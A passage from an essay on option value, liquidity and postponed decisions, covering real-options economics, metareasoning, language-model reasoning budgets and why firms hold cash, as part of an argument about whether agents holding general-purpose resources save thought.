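Economists have used "option value" for two of these quantities. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version, the *quasi-option value*, is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, as Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* Dixit and Pindyck's version is the net gain from being able to wait. For the factory that costs 1,600, the first is 227 and the second is 173. With a cost of 1,200, the first is 45 and the second is zero, because the firm would lose by waiting and can build now instead. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not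 equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) corrected an earlier claim that the two were the same.

Pindyck describes building as "killing" the firm's option to invest, so the full cost of building now is the 1,600 plus the 773 that the option is worth, which is more than the factory's value of 2,200. In the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but seemed harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other land with oil, while spending less on developing it. Pindyck explains this the same way, as companies buying the right to decide later whether to develop the land.

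### When waiting has value

The firm gains from waiting only if building is costly to reverse, useful information will arrive, and the opportunity will last.

If the firm could sell the factory back next year for the full 1,600, it should build now. It would earn 200 this year and get its money back if the price fell. It would only need to compare this year's revenue with a year's interest on the cost, the rule that *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* gives for reversible investments. At a resale price of 1,480, building now would be as good as waiting. But the firm will want to sell only if the price of widgets has fallen, and the factory will then be worth just 1,100 to any other widget maker. Pindyck makes the same point about steel plants. Even almost-new cars and computers, which many industries can use, resell for well below their purchase price, partly because buyers can't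 judge their quality.

Information adds to the value of waiting only if it could change the decision. If the price will be 250 or 150 instead of 300 or 100, a factory that costs 1,600 will be worth 1,650 even at the lower price, so the firm would build it regardless of what it learned. Waiting is then worth 545, the same as for the firm that learned nothing. The OECD also notes that delay brings no gain if nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

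Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) gives the example of a research programme whose cost and feasibility become clear only as the firm spends money on it, which gives the firm a reason to start early. An agent that keeps all its money in the bank will learn next year's widget price but may never learn whether its own research would have worked. But when firms can learn from each other's research, each has a reason to let the others go first, and they may all end up waiting.

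An opportunity may also disappear while the agent waits. A competitor may enter a market with room for only one firm, or a patent or mining lease may expire. If the firm cannot build later, it should build now, since 600 is better than nothing.

### Money as a flexible position

The firm's 1,600 gives it flexibility, which it loses by building the factory. In *Flexibility and the demand for money* (1974), the economist Steven Goldman gave this kind of flexibility as a reason for holding money. Joseph Ostroy and Robert Jones, whose model explained why a hunter might trade game for salt, developed a more general theory. An early version of it, the 1976 working paper *Liquidity as Flexibility*, cites both Goldman and Henry.

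Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, define flexibility by what an agent can switch to and what switching costs. Let *G(a, c)* be all the positions an agent can reach from position *a* by spending no more than *c* on the switch. Then *a* is more flexible than *a′* if, for every *c*,

$$G(a',c)\setminus\{a'\}\subseteq G(a,c)$$

The formula leaves out *a′* itself because staying put costs nothing. It is close to Kapur's definition of liquidity but also counts the cost of switching. Someone with $20,000 in the bank can buy a $20,000 boat with little more trouble than finding one. If the owner of a $20,000 car can sell it for only $16,000, she needs another $4,000 to buy the same boat. The bank balance is more flexible, even though both people can end up with the boat.

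Jones and Ostroy linked the value of a flexible position to how much information an agent expects to receive. Suppose an agent has 100 credits to put into one of two businesses. One will return 140 and the other 80, but the agent has no idea which, so investing now is worth 110 on average. If it waits a few months, it will get a tip about which business is better, but starting late will cost it 10. A tip that is right half the time is useless, so waiting is worth 100. If the tip is right two times in three, waiting is worth 110, the same as investing now. If it is always right, waiting is worth 130. The agent starts with the same beliefs in every case, but it expects a more reliable tip to change them more.

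Salanié and Treich found in *Option Value and Flexibility* (2009) that expecting more information does not always make it better to stay flexible. They also identified the kinds of model in which the effect is definite, which include all the classical ones.

The information can be about the agent itself. Kreps's diner will learn on the night whether she wants fish or steak. Leijonhufvud's *Hicks on Time and Money* (1984) quotes a similar point from Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939), that people can't predict with any precision what they will want to buy or sell later. Hicks thought this was ultimately why people don't arrange more of their trades in advance. They postpone some decisions until they know better, and they need something to hold in the meantime.

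In *The Crisis in Keynesian Economics* (1974), Hicks argued that liquidity is a property of a sequence of choices rather than of any single choice. It concerns things that are "unknown now, but will become known in time", a category he thought a theory of liquidity needed in addition to the known and the unknown. Tomorrow's weather is an example. If an agent would never find out which of the two businesses was better, it would have no reason to keep its credits.

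The economist G. L. S. Shackle went further and called liquidity, in some sense and degree, a substitute for knowledge. How much people value a thing depends on how precisely they think they know what it will do for them. When they know too little, they can hold something liquid and postpone the choice until they have better data or understand the data better. Shackle thought this explained why people hold money both for ordinary payments and to speculate. Money is only a partial substitute, though, since the agent with 100 credits has avoided choosing the wrong business so far but still doesn't know which one to choose.

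### Can the agent give probabilities?

The firm in Dixit and Pindyck's example knows that the price will be either 300 or 100, with equal probability. Jones and Ostroy's agents also know how likely they are to change their minds. Hicks and Shackle doubted that people usually know this much.

Leijonhufvud used his own reading of Hicks as an example. He was sure he would learn something the next time he read Hicks, but he didn't know what, so he thought he should keep some flexibility rather than commit fully to his present assessment. He couldn't have listed the possible lessons and given each a probability. He argued that agents like this don't fit naturally into the usual economic models, in which people choose the best plan from a known set.

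Shackle thought theorists had to "reject rationality or time". If agents can foresee every possible situation, they can settle everything on the first day, as in the Arrow–Debreu model, leaving nothing to decide later. Otherwise, they can't work out the best plan. Hicks looked for a middle way. Bianco (2014) argues in *Hicks' thread (out of the equilibrium labyrinth)* that risks nobody can measure in advance were central to Hicks's thinking throughout his career. As early as 1931, Hicks called measurable risk "a limiting case, and not a very important one".

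Bianco suggests that if people could measure all risks, they wouldn't need to hold money, because they could buy insurance and lend the rest until the day they planned to spend it. That seems too strong, because measurable risk is enough to give money option value. Someone who knows there is a one in ten chance that her boiler will break this winter has a good reason to keep enough money at hand to repair it, unless she can insure against it cheaply. The disagreement is about whether measurable risk explains most of the money people hold.

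An agent may not need exact probabilities to decide whether to wait. The firm with the 1,600 factory should wait unless the chance of a price rise is above 88%, so it only has to judge whether a rise is that likely. Even if it has no idea of the probabilities, waiting may help it learn them, as the OECD notes. But the firm can calculate the 88% only because it knows the two possible prices. Leijonhufvud had no such figures for what he might learn from Hicks, and an agent that holds money for purposes it hasn't thought of yet is in much the same position.

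### Agents that think for free

Option value alone does not show that postponing a choice saves thought. Traeger writes the problem of an agent that can act now or later as

$$\max_{x_1}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_2}\,v(x_1,x_2,\theta)\right]$$

Here *x*₁ is what the agent does now, *x*₂ is what it does later, *θ* is what it will have learned by then, and *v* is how good the result is. The agent finds the best later action for every possible piece of news (the inner maximum), averages the resulting values of *v*, and then chooses what to do now. In the model, none of this takes effort.

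An agent that follows this formula has to think more than one that ignores the possibility of waiting. The firm can find that building now is worth 600 from average prices alone, but to find that waiting is worth 773, it also has to work out what it would do at each price. The work can grow much faster with money, because money has many possible uses. If an agent has 20 possible uses for its money and each may turn out well or badly, there are 1,048,576 combinations of outcomes. The agent can take shortcuts if the uses resemble each other or don't compete for the same money, but it first has to know that one of these is true.

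An agent can also postpone a choice to save thought now, even if waiting would bring it no useful information. Suppose the agent in the shop with ten goods already knows its tastes, and the prices will never change. Nothing it could learn by next month would improve its choice, so the option value of holding credits is zero. It might still prefer to choose next month because it is busy today.

The two reasons for postponing therefore support different parts of the postponement argument. Its fourth premise was that deciding later either takes no more thinking than deciding now or brings benefits that make up for the extra thinking. Option value supports only the second alternative. A firm that waits a year has to check the price and decide again, but it still comes out ahead if the extra effort costs less than 173. This partly answers Gallow. An agent that holds general-purpose resources may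 have more to think about over its lifetime and still be better off, as long as it learns enough while it waits. If the factory costs 1,200, however, any extra thought about waiting would add to a loss.

### Deciding without the full calculation

To calculate its option value exactly, an agent would have to examine the future uses it hoped to leave for later. This is a problem for the ranking premise, which requires the agent to know roughly how much a larger holding is worth without listing its uses. The natural reply is that the agent can use a rule of thumb.

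Pindyck's paper contains the material for one. In a model by the economists McDonald and Siegel, the value of a project changes unpredictably all the time, and the firm should invest when that value reaches

$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I$$

where *I* is the cost and *β* depends on the interest rate, the income the firm gives up by waiting, and how much the project's value fluctuates. If interest and lost income are both 4% a year and the value typically moves by 20% a year, *β* is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the value moves by 30%, it should wait until the project is worth about 2.8 times its cost.

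The rule "wait until it is worth twice its cost" works fairly well for the widget factory, although the factory doesn't fit that model. If the factory costs 1,600, it is worth 1.4 times its cost, and the rule correctly tells the firm to wait. At 1,200 the ratio is 1.8, so the firm waits when it should build, but it loses only 45 of the 1,000 it would gain by building now. The rule is wrong only if the cost is between 1,100 and 1,283, and the loss is never more than 100. The usual business-school rule, to build whenever a project is worth more than its cost, can do much worse. At a cost of 2,100, a firm following it would build at once and gain 100, when waiting was worth 545.

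But a rule like this can fail badly when circumstances change. Suppose the factory costs 1,700 and the price has risen to 300. The factory is now worth 3,300, slightly less than twice its cost. No more news is coming, so the firm should build, but if it follows the rule it will never build and will forgo a gain of 1,600.

Another shortcut is to consider only bad news. If the widget price might rise to 500 instead of 300, building now and waiting both become more valuable, but the difference between them is still 173. The firm would build after good news anyway, so how good the news is doesn't affect the decision. The firm only needs to estimate how likely it is to regret building, how much it would lose, and what a year's delay would cost.

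A firm whose only alternative to building a widget factory is to do nothing needs to consider only bad news about the factory, which saves it work. An agent whose money has many uses saves less, because it may regret building the factory even if the widget price rises. If a bakery would have been worth more, the agent has lost by committing its money to widgets. To know how much it might regret the factory, it has to consider how well the bakery, and everything else it could have bought, might turn out. A more general-purpose resource gives it more of these alternatives to consider.

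The agent could also learn from experience, as John does when he estimates his marginal value of money. If it has kept 1,000 credits in reserve for ten years, and this has let it avoid a loss or take an opportunity worth about 200 credits five times, the reserve has brought in about 100 credits a year. The agent can compare this with the 60 credits a year it might earn by lending the money. Like John's estimate, this one is unreliable for much larger sums. But the agent doesn't need to know what the next five occasions will be, so this method suits Leijonhufvud's kind of uncertainty better than a formula does.

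Leijonhufvud points to the economist Ronald Heiner for a fuller treatment of such agents. Heiner argued in 1983 that if an agent can't reliably tell when departing from a simple rule would help, it may do better to follow the rule than to respond to each new situation. Following the rule can then be better, as well as quicker, than attempting the exact calculation.

The available estimates don't settle how much an agent loses by estimating option value only roughly. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. An agent with little time to think might do better to spend it on those values. However, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly required to act now instead of learning for another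 year was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. That figure measures how much they valued the chance to learn, which they may have misjudged.

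## Whether postponing reduces thinking or only moves it

An agent that waits for information can think more and still benefit, because it makes better decisions. Waiting can also reduce how much the agent thinks, since it doesn't have to plan for things that never happen.

Suppose an agent can use its money in ten ways and will be in one of five circumstances next month, such as being ill or out of work. A complete plan assigns a use to each circumstance, so there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible plans. An agent that waits to see which circumstance arises has to evaluate only ten uses.

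An agent that plans ahead can find the best use for each circumstance separately. Only one circumstance will arise, so what the agent should do if it is ill doesn't depend on what it would do if it were out of work. Planning this way takes 50 evaluations and gives the best of the 100,000 plans. The agent that waits does a fifth of this work. Its saving is ten-thousandfold only when compared with a very bad planner that goes through all 100,000 plans.

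A planner can also prepare for one circumstance and think again if another arises. If all five circumstances are equally likely, this takes 10 evaluations now, with an 80% chance of needing 10 more later.

| Method | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|
| Compare all complete plans | 100,000 |
| Find the best use for each circumstance | 50 |
| Plan for one circumstance and think again if another arises | 18 |
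| Wait and see | 10 |

If one circumstance has a 90% chance of arising, planning for it takes only 11 evaluations on average, and waiting saves hardly anything.

The factor by which waiting reduces evaluations depends on the number of circumstances, not the number of uses. With 1,000 uses, the careful planner needs 5,000 evaluations and the agent that waits needs 1,000, still a fivefold difference. But the later choice is a hundred times longer than it was with 10 uses, and waiting doesn't shorten it. An agent that worries about long menus, as Gallow does, also needs a way to search only part of the menu when it chooses.

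Some choices link the circumstances together. If the agent buys health insurance, it has more to spend when it is ill and less when it is well, so it has to consider both at once. It can't avoid this work by waiting, because nobody will insure it against an illness it already has.

### Thinking before or after paying

An agent that waits has less to think about, but it starts thinking later and so acts later. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) models this trade-off. The agent can pay for a project, and a period later one of two circumstances arises. In each, it must choose between a safe action with a known return and a risky one whose return it can work out by thinking, which takes time. It can think before it pays or after it sees which circumstance has arisen. The project is worth paying for whatever the agent works out, so there is no option value in the usual sense.

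Suppose the safe action returns 100, and the risky one returns 200 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The two circumstances are equally likely. Each period of thought has a 50% chance of settling what to do in one of them, and the agent values a return 10% less for each period it waits. The model then gives the following values.

| When the agent thinks | Average periods of thought | Value if the project costs 50 | Value if the project costs 80 |
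|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a circumstance arises | 2 | 80.9 | 50.9 |
| Before paying, about one circumstance, and about the other only if the risky action turns out badly in the first | 3.4 | 79.7 | 53.4 |
| Before paying, about both circumstances | 4 | 77.7 | 52.9 |

(The 3.4 periods include the thinking the agent does later if it meets a circumstance it hasn't considered.)

Leaving the thinking until after paying takes the least thought at either price, but it is the best policy only for the cheaper project. Thinking before paying delays both the cost and the return, while thinking after paying delays only the return because the money is already spent. This difference matters more when the project is expensive, so the agent with the 80-credit project should do some of its thinking in advance, even though it will think more in total.

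Buying a general-purpose resource is a project of this kind, since the buyer pays now and decides on a use later. The model suggests that an agent should buy a cheap resource and think about its uses later, but should think about some likely uses before paying a high price. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also proved that when there are enough possible circumstances, the agent should leave all its thinking until after it has paid. For the project that costs 80, nine equally likely circumstances are enough.

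They also found that fast thinkers postpone more than slow ones, because they lose less time by thinking after paying. If this carries over to AI, systems that think quickly have more reason than people to acquire resources first and work out the uses later.

*Satisficing Contracts*, a companion paper by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, applies the idea to agreements between two parties. A contract can leave some future transactions open and give one party the right to decide them. That party can then put off thinking about them, much as someone with money can put off thinking about what to buy. But the parties tend to settle conflicts at the start by writing more complete contracts.

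### The same cost, a period later

Even if waiting removes none of the work, an agent may prefer to do it later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, describe agents that differ in how much they mind choosing from a large menu. If an agent receives *z* now and will choose from the menu *A* next period, its value is

$$U_t(z,A)=v(z)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a\in A}\big(U_{t+1}(a)+\varepsilon_a\big)-\kappa\log|A|\right]$$

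Here *v(z)* is how much the agent likes *z*, *δ* is the discount factor, and |*A*| is the number of options on the menu. Each *ε* is a random change in an option's appeal when the agent chooses. A longer menu is more likely to contain something unusually appealing, which raises the maximum. The last term is a penalty for menu size, scaled by the agent's *choice aversion*, *κ*.

With *n* equally good options, the random changes add log *n* to the value of the menu and the penalty subtracts *κ* log *n*. An agent with *κ* = 0 therefore always wants more options. At *κ* = 1 it doesn't care whether a menu has one option or eight equally good ones, and at *κ* = 2 it would rather have just one.

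Fudenberg and Strzalecki proved that agents with a higher *κ* have a stronger preference for deciding late. Suppose an agent with *κ* = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9 will receive one of eight equally good items two periods from now. It can choose the item next period or when the item arrives. Either way, having to choose lowers its utility by log 8, or about 2.08, at the time of the choice. Discounted to today, the loss is 1.87 if it chooses next period and 1.68 if it chooses a period later, so deciding later is better by about 0.19.

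An agent that waits still faces the same eight items with the same penalty. It gains only because it gives less weight to a penalty that comes later, so with a discount factor of 1 it would gain nothing. Impatience has the opposite effect in Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model. Thinking there takes time and delays the return, so an agent that cares less about the future does more of its thinking before it pays.

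The choice-averse agent also dislikes the larger menus that come with more power. If it has 16 equally good items to choose from instead of eight, the penalty for choosing rises from 2.08 to 2.77. Discounted to today, the penalty for choosing from 16 items two periods from now is 2.25, which is worse than choosing from eight next period. The agent would prefer the larger choice only if it came at least three periods after the smaller one. A model that explains why an agent postpones choices can therefore also explain why it wouldn't want more options.

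The agent will still accept an addition that is good enough. With *κ* = 2 and eight equally good items, it wants a ninth if it expects to pick that item more than 21% of the time. It would pick a ninth item no better than the others only 11% of the time.

Choice aversion can even be a reason not to hold money. In another of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's examples, a reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue as it comes out. Without a subscription she can skip the dull issues, but she has to keep deciding. If she would skip one issue in five, and price makes no difference, she will probably subscribe if her *κ* is above 0.32. Fudenberg and Strzalecki mention the choice between liquid and illiquid assets as a similar problem. An agent with *κ* = 2 likes to postpone a choice it can't avoid, but it would rather tie up its money and not have the choice at all.

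In this model the penalty depends on the length of the whole menu, whereas Ergin and Sarver's agent can ignore options without effort. If the agent with *κ* = 2 could also ignore all but one of its equally good items, it would face no penalty for choosing, and 16 items would be no worse than eight. That would remove the objection to accumulating options, but also the only reason this model gives for postponing the choice. The agent might still have some reason to wait if the items differed and finding the good ones took work.

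It isn't clear how many people resemble any of these agents. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how often people who prefer larger or smaller menus also prefer earlier or later decisions. They noted that people sometimes decide early to get a decision over with, or so they won't have to remember to make it.

### Paying for information

In models of *rational inattention*, an agent chooses what to find out, and learning lowers its utility, usually in proportion to how much its uncertainty falls. Uncertainty is measured by *entropy*, which rises by one bit whenever the number of equally likely possibilities doubles, so finding out which of eight equally likely uses is best removes three bits. Steiner, Stewart and Matějka point out in *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (2016) that, under this assumption, it makes no difference how the agent spreads its learning over time. Removing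 one bit a day for three days lowers utility by the same total as removing all three today, apart from discounting.

Waiting reduces the thinking an agent must do if some of the information it needs will arrive anyway. If next week's news will rule out four of the eight uses, the agent will have only two bits left to work out. The agent in the earlier example saves work in the same way, because it learns without effort which of the five circumstances it is in.

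An agent that expects free information has less reason to find things out for itself. In one of Steiner and colleagues' applications, the agent can learn so much less on its own that it makes the right choice less often with free information than without it. It is still better off, because it saves more on learning than it loses through mistakes.

They also studied an agent that can learn only a limited amount per period and has to decide when to act. Agents with a moderate capacity to learn wait longest. A likely reason is that a very slow learner gains little by waiting, while a very fast one soon knows enough to act. If so, an agent that gets better at thinking may postpone more at first and then less.

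### Leaving blanks in a plan

In *least-commitment planning*, a method from computer science, a program makes each choice in a plan only when there is a reason to. Suppose a program is planning a meal of three dishes, and the cook has to chop the ingredients for each dish before frying them. The six steps can be ordered in 720 ways, 90 of which work. A simple planner might pick one of the 90 and later find that one dish needs the fat left over from another. If it has put those two dishes in the wrong order, it has to go back and change the plan.

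A least-commitment planner records three constraints, one for each dish, that chopping comes before frying, and leaves the rest of the order open. When information about the fat becomes available, the planner adds a fourth constraint without having to undo anything. It can also leave objects open, by planning to use "a pan" and choosing which pan once the amount of food is known.

This kind of postponement can reduce total thinking, even without discounting, because the planner avoids arbitrary choices that it would later have to revise. But each check takes more work, because the planner has to make sure that none of the orderings it still allows would spoil a later step.

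Money lets an agent leave similar blanks in its plans. Someone who brings cash on a trip can plan to "buy dinner somewhere" without choosing a restaurant. Leaving this blank is useful if other decisions, such as where to spend the afternoon, will help her fill it. But she may be unable to fill it if every restaurant near where she ends up is closed.

### Deciding whether to think

An agent also needs some way to tell which questions to think about now and which to leave. Computer scientists call this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a general theory in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated each piece of thinking as an action with a cost and a benefit. For a single computation *c*, the value is

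$$\text{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, *b′* is what it will believe after the computation, and *U(a)* is how good the action *a* is. Like information, thinking has value only if it might change what the agent does. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains the full definition, which also allows for computations the agent might do afterwards. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

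Suppose one use of an agent's money is worth 60, and another is equally likely to be worth 40 or 76. If the agent chooses without further thought, it should take the 60, since the other use is worth 58 on average. If it first works out what the second use is worth, it can expect 68, because it will take the better option and get 60 half the time and 76 the other half. If the thinking costs 3, its net value is 68 − 60 − 3 = 5, so the agent should do it.

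If there is only a 30% chance that the agent will ever have to make this choice, thinking about it today has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 lost in effort. The agent should think about it only if the choice comes up. This plan has an expected value of 0.3 × (8 − 3) = 1.5.

If the chance is 50%, thinking today is worth 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1, so it would be worthwhile. But waiting is worth 0.5 × (8 − 3) = 2.5, because the agent then does the thinking only half the time. An agent that asked only whether thinking was worthwhile would start too early, so it should also ask whether it could do the same thinking later.

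Metareasoning takes effort too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that choosing the best way to deliberate may require an extremely large amount of computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that doing some metareasoning can be better than doing none or trying to do it perfectly. One shortcut is to consider only the immediate benefit of the next computation. This can go wrong when several steps of thought are useful only together. For example, if finding out whether the second use was worth 76 took two steps, and the first step alone could never change the agent's choice, an agent using the shortcut would never start.

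An agent that has postponed many choices may also have to keep checking whether it is time to think about each one. It needs a way to check that takes little thinking, such as waiting for an event that makes the choice urgent. Otherwise, the checks could use up much of the thinking it saved by postponing.

### How AI systems ration their thinking

Language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer but uses more compute. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's value of computation to deciding when to reason this way. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude models decide for each request whether to think and how much. Developers can set an effort level. At the lowest, the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the highest it always thinks.

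An agent working on a long task has to decide repeatedly whether to make a new plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often a language model should do this, using a survival game similar to Minecraft and a search through a network of linked points. The model did best when it planned at moderate intervals. Planning at every step was worse, and in the network search it also caused the most backtracking. The researchers suggest that frequent planning makes behaviour unstable because each new plan may send the agent in a different direction. Keeping every choice open can therefore cause problems besides the time spent thinking, if the agent keeps changing its mind.

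Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work well, since it tended to plan either always or never. But after Paglieri and colleagues trained a much smaller model to decide when to plan, it slightly outperformed the large one in the survival game while producing 85% less text.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, studied a situation closer to that of an agent with money to spend. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions and a single reasoning budget to share among the questions. The models could see how many points each question was worth. The five models the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on an average of 4.0 questions out of 5 but only 8.1 out of 20. One of the other two, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, worked on 4.5 questions out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20.

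These models' deliberation sets grew much more slowly than their menus, as they must for the postponement argument to work. But the models were bad at choosing what to think about. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and the number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much they reasoned about it. Asking them to plan made them spread their effort over more questions, but didn't direct it to the valuable ones. A large menu needn't overwhelm an agent, but an agent that just starts at the top may get little benefit from the rest.

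Stronger models do better with a separate process for deciding what to work on. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a controller reviews progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. The controller's own thinking uses the same budget. On a test in which agents reconstruct computer programs with up to 1,200 model calls per problem, the system passed 71.5% of the checks using GPT-5.5, compared with 63.7% for an agent that used the same model but chose each action in a single step.

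With small budgets, the controller's overhead could make results worse, but with larger ones the controller kept improving after the simpler agent had stopped. This complicates the view that an agent can acquire compute without having more to decide. A larger budget lets the agent do more, but to use it well the agent must make more decisions about which results to trust, what to build on and when to stop. Dahal and colleagues' results suggest that these decisions can be worth their overhead, which is the weaker of the two possibilities that the postponement premise allows.

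### When early planning is cheaper

Waiting saves the most thought when there are many possible circumstances, none very likely, and thinking takes as much effort now as later. An agent may do better to plan early if it will have to act quickly. Suppose each of the ten evaluations takes an hour, and the agent will have only three hours to act once it knows its circumstances. If it waits, it can evaluate just three uses. This is why people learn in advance where the fire exits are, although most will never need to know.

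Repeated decisions can also favour early planning, but they are a better reason to remember one's conclusions than to reach them early. Suppose one of the five circumstances arises at random every month. An agent that thinks afresh each time does 120 evaluations in a year, compared with 50 for one that plans for all five at the start. An agent that waits and remembers its answers needs about 47 on average, because it thinks about each circumstance at most once and may never meet some of them. The exception is when each occasion differs a little, as with issues of a magazine. The reader then has no earlier answer to reuse, and she can avoid deciding every time only by settling on a rule or a subscription.

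Early planning is also attractive when the agent has nothing else to do. In the example with five circumstances, planning for all of them takes five times as many evaluations as waiting, so it is better if an evaluation now requires giving up less than a fifth of what it would later. Computers often meet this condition because their owners can't save idle hours for later. A computer that plans overnight may use little more than electricity, while the same work the next day would delay other jobs. Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, studied how a computer should divide its idle time among problems it might face later.

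Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tried this with language models. They split mathematics problems into background information and a question, and had the models work through the background before receiving the question. The models then needed about a fifth as much compute to answer with the same accuracy, not counting the compute already used on the background. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question, including the earlier work, was 40% of the cost with only one question. This calculation assumed that compute costs ten times as much while a user is waiting for an answer.

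Thinking in advance helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. But someone who holds money because she has no idea what she will need doesn't know which plans to make, even if she has a free evening to make them.

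## What holding costs, and when waiting does not end

Someone who has made no plans for her money still has to choose what form to keep it in, such as cash, bonds or shares, and which bank or broker will hold it. She also has to protect it from thieves and inflation, and check now and then that these arrangements still make sense. The third premise of the postponement argument is that all this takes few decisions.

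An investor can settle many decisions about her money once. A rule such as "60% in shares and 40% in bonds, rebalanced every January" works as well for $10 million as for $10,000, because it deals in percentages. Other decisions multiply as the holding grows. American deposit insurance generally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a saver who wants full cover needs one bank for $250,000 and 40 banks for $10 million. She could buy government bonds instead of opening 40 accounts, but a small saver doesn't have to make that choice.

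Reviews fall somewhere in between. Suppose each review takes time worth $100. Her arrangements are ideal just after a review, but they gradually go out of date, and a year later she is losing money at a rate of 2% a year compared with the best arrangement. The number of reviews a year that keeps the combined cost of effort and losses lowest is

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{aW}{2b}}$$

where *W* is the size of the holding, *b* is the cost of a review, and *a* is how fast the arrangements go out of date (here 0.02). She should review $10,000 once a year and $1 million ten times a year. A holding 100 times larger needs only ten times as many reviews, and the combined cost falls from 2% of the holding to 0.2%. The economist William Baumol found a similar square-root rule in 1952 for how often people should withdraw cash from the bank.

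The premise that a larger holding doesn't bring more decisions now looks sound for money, as long as the money stays in the same few forms. A millionaire who starts to consider vineyards and private companies has more to review each time. A saver can pay an adviser to make the decisions, but then she has to choose the adviser and check that he is acting in her interest. The premise is weaker for compute, since unused hours can't be saved for later.

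### Why firms hold cash

Companies are useful evidence because they publish how much cash they hold. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, found that the average American industrial firm's ratio of cash to total assets more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By 2006, the average firm had enough cash to pay off all its debts.

Bates and colleagues give precaution as the main explanation. Firms' income had become riskier, so they had more reason to keep something in reserve. Firms also did more research and development, kept smaller stocks of goods, and were owed less by their customers. The smaller stocks fit the idea of postponed choice. A warehouse of spare parts protects a firm only against running out of those parts, while the same value in cash also helps if a customer goes bankrupt or a machine breaks.

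The conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway is an extreme case. Its cash reached a then-record $381.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Rajbhandari, 2025, *Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway cash pile soars to $382 billion*) and was $377.4 billion a year later (Funk, 2026, *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock*). *The biggest takeaway from Berkshire Hathaway's latest quarter* (MarketWatch, 2026) used a lower figure of $357 billion, which would still buy any American company except the 28 largest. Berkshire's chief executive, Greg Abel, calls the cash "dry powder" that lets the company act at a moment's notice (Fortune, 2026).

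Berkshire keeps this money in cash and short-term government debt. Replacing bills as they mature takes much the same kind of decision for $377 billion as for $377 million. The larger cost is lost income. Berkshire gives up about $3.8 billion a year for every percentage point by which the holding earns less than what the company would otherwise have bought.

Having so much money also leaves fewer uses worth considering. *伯克希尔三季报* (樊, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Berkshire completed the purchase of a chemicals business for about $9.4 billion and a housebuilder for about $6.8 billion. Together these cost about 4% of its cash. In the third quarter it also spent $9.6 billion on its own shares, and its cash still grew by almost $12 billion. A $10 million business might be an excellent investment, but it would make too little difference to Berkshire to be worth Abel's time.

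### Spare cash and bad purchases

Shareholders who leave cash in a company let its managers decide how to use it, and the managers may not want what the shareholders want. The economist Michael Jensen saw this as a serious problem. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) credits him with radically changing how economists think about why firms pay out cash to shareholders.

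*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines *free cash flow* as the cash a firm has left after funding every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would do best if the firm paid this money out to them, but managers have reasons to keep it. A growing firm gives them more power, higher pay and more senior posts to promote people into, and with cash in hand, they don't have to convince lenders or new investors that their plans are good.

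Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Pindyck explained oil companies' purchases of leases in the mid-1980s as a sensible way to keep their options open, but Jensen's account of the years before is much less flattering. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry too large, but its ten largest companies still had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984.

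Oil managers spent much of the industry's money looking for more oil. Jensen cites estimates that for each dollar they spent, they found oil worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought companies in other industries. Mobil bought a retailer, for example, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Jensen ranks these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, and blames partly bad luck and partly the managers' lack of knowledge of the businesses they were buying.

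The cash saved these managers some deliberation, since they didn't have to work out a case to persuade a lender. But shareholders would have wanted them to do that thinking.

Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, tested the idea on a larger scale with takeovers from 1977 to 1993. Cash-rich firms were more likely to attempt acquisitions, especially in unrelated industries. Judging by share prices, they destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held. After the mergers, the combined companies' operating performance fell by more than expected.

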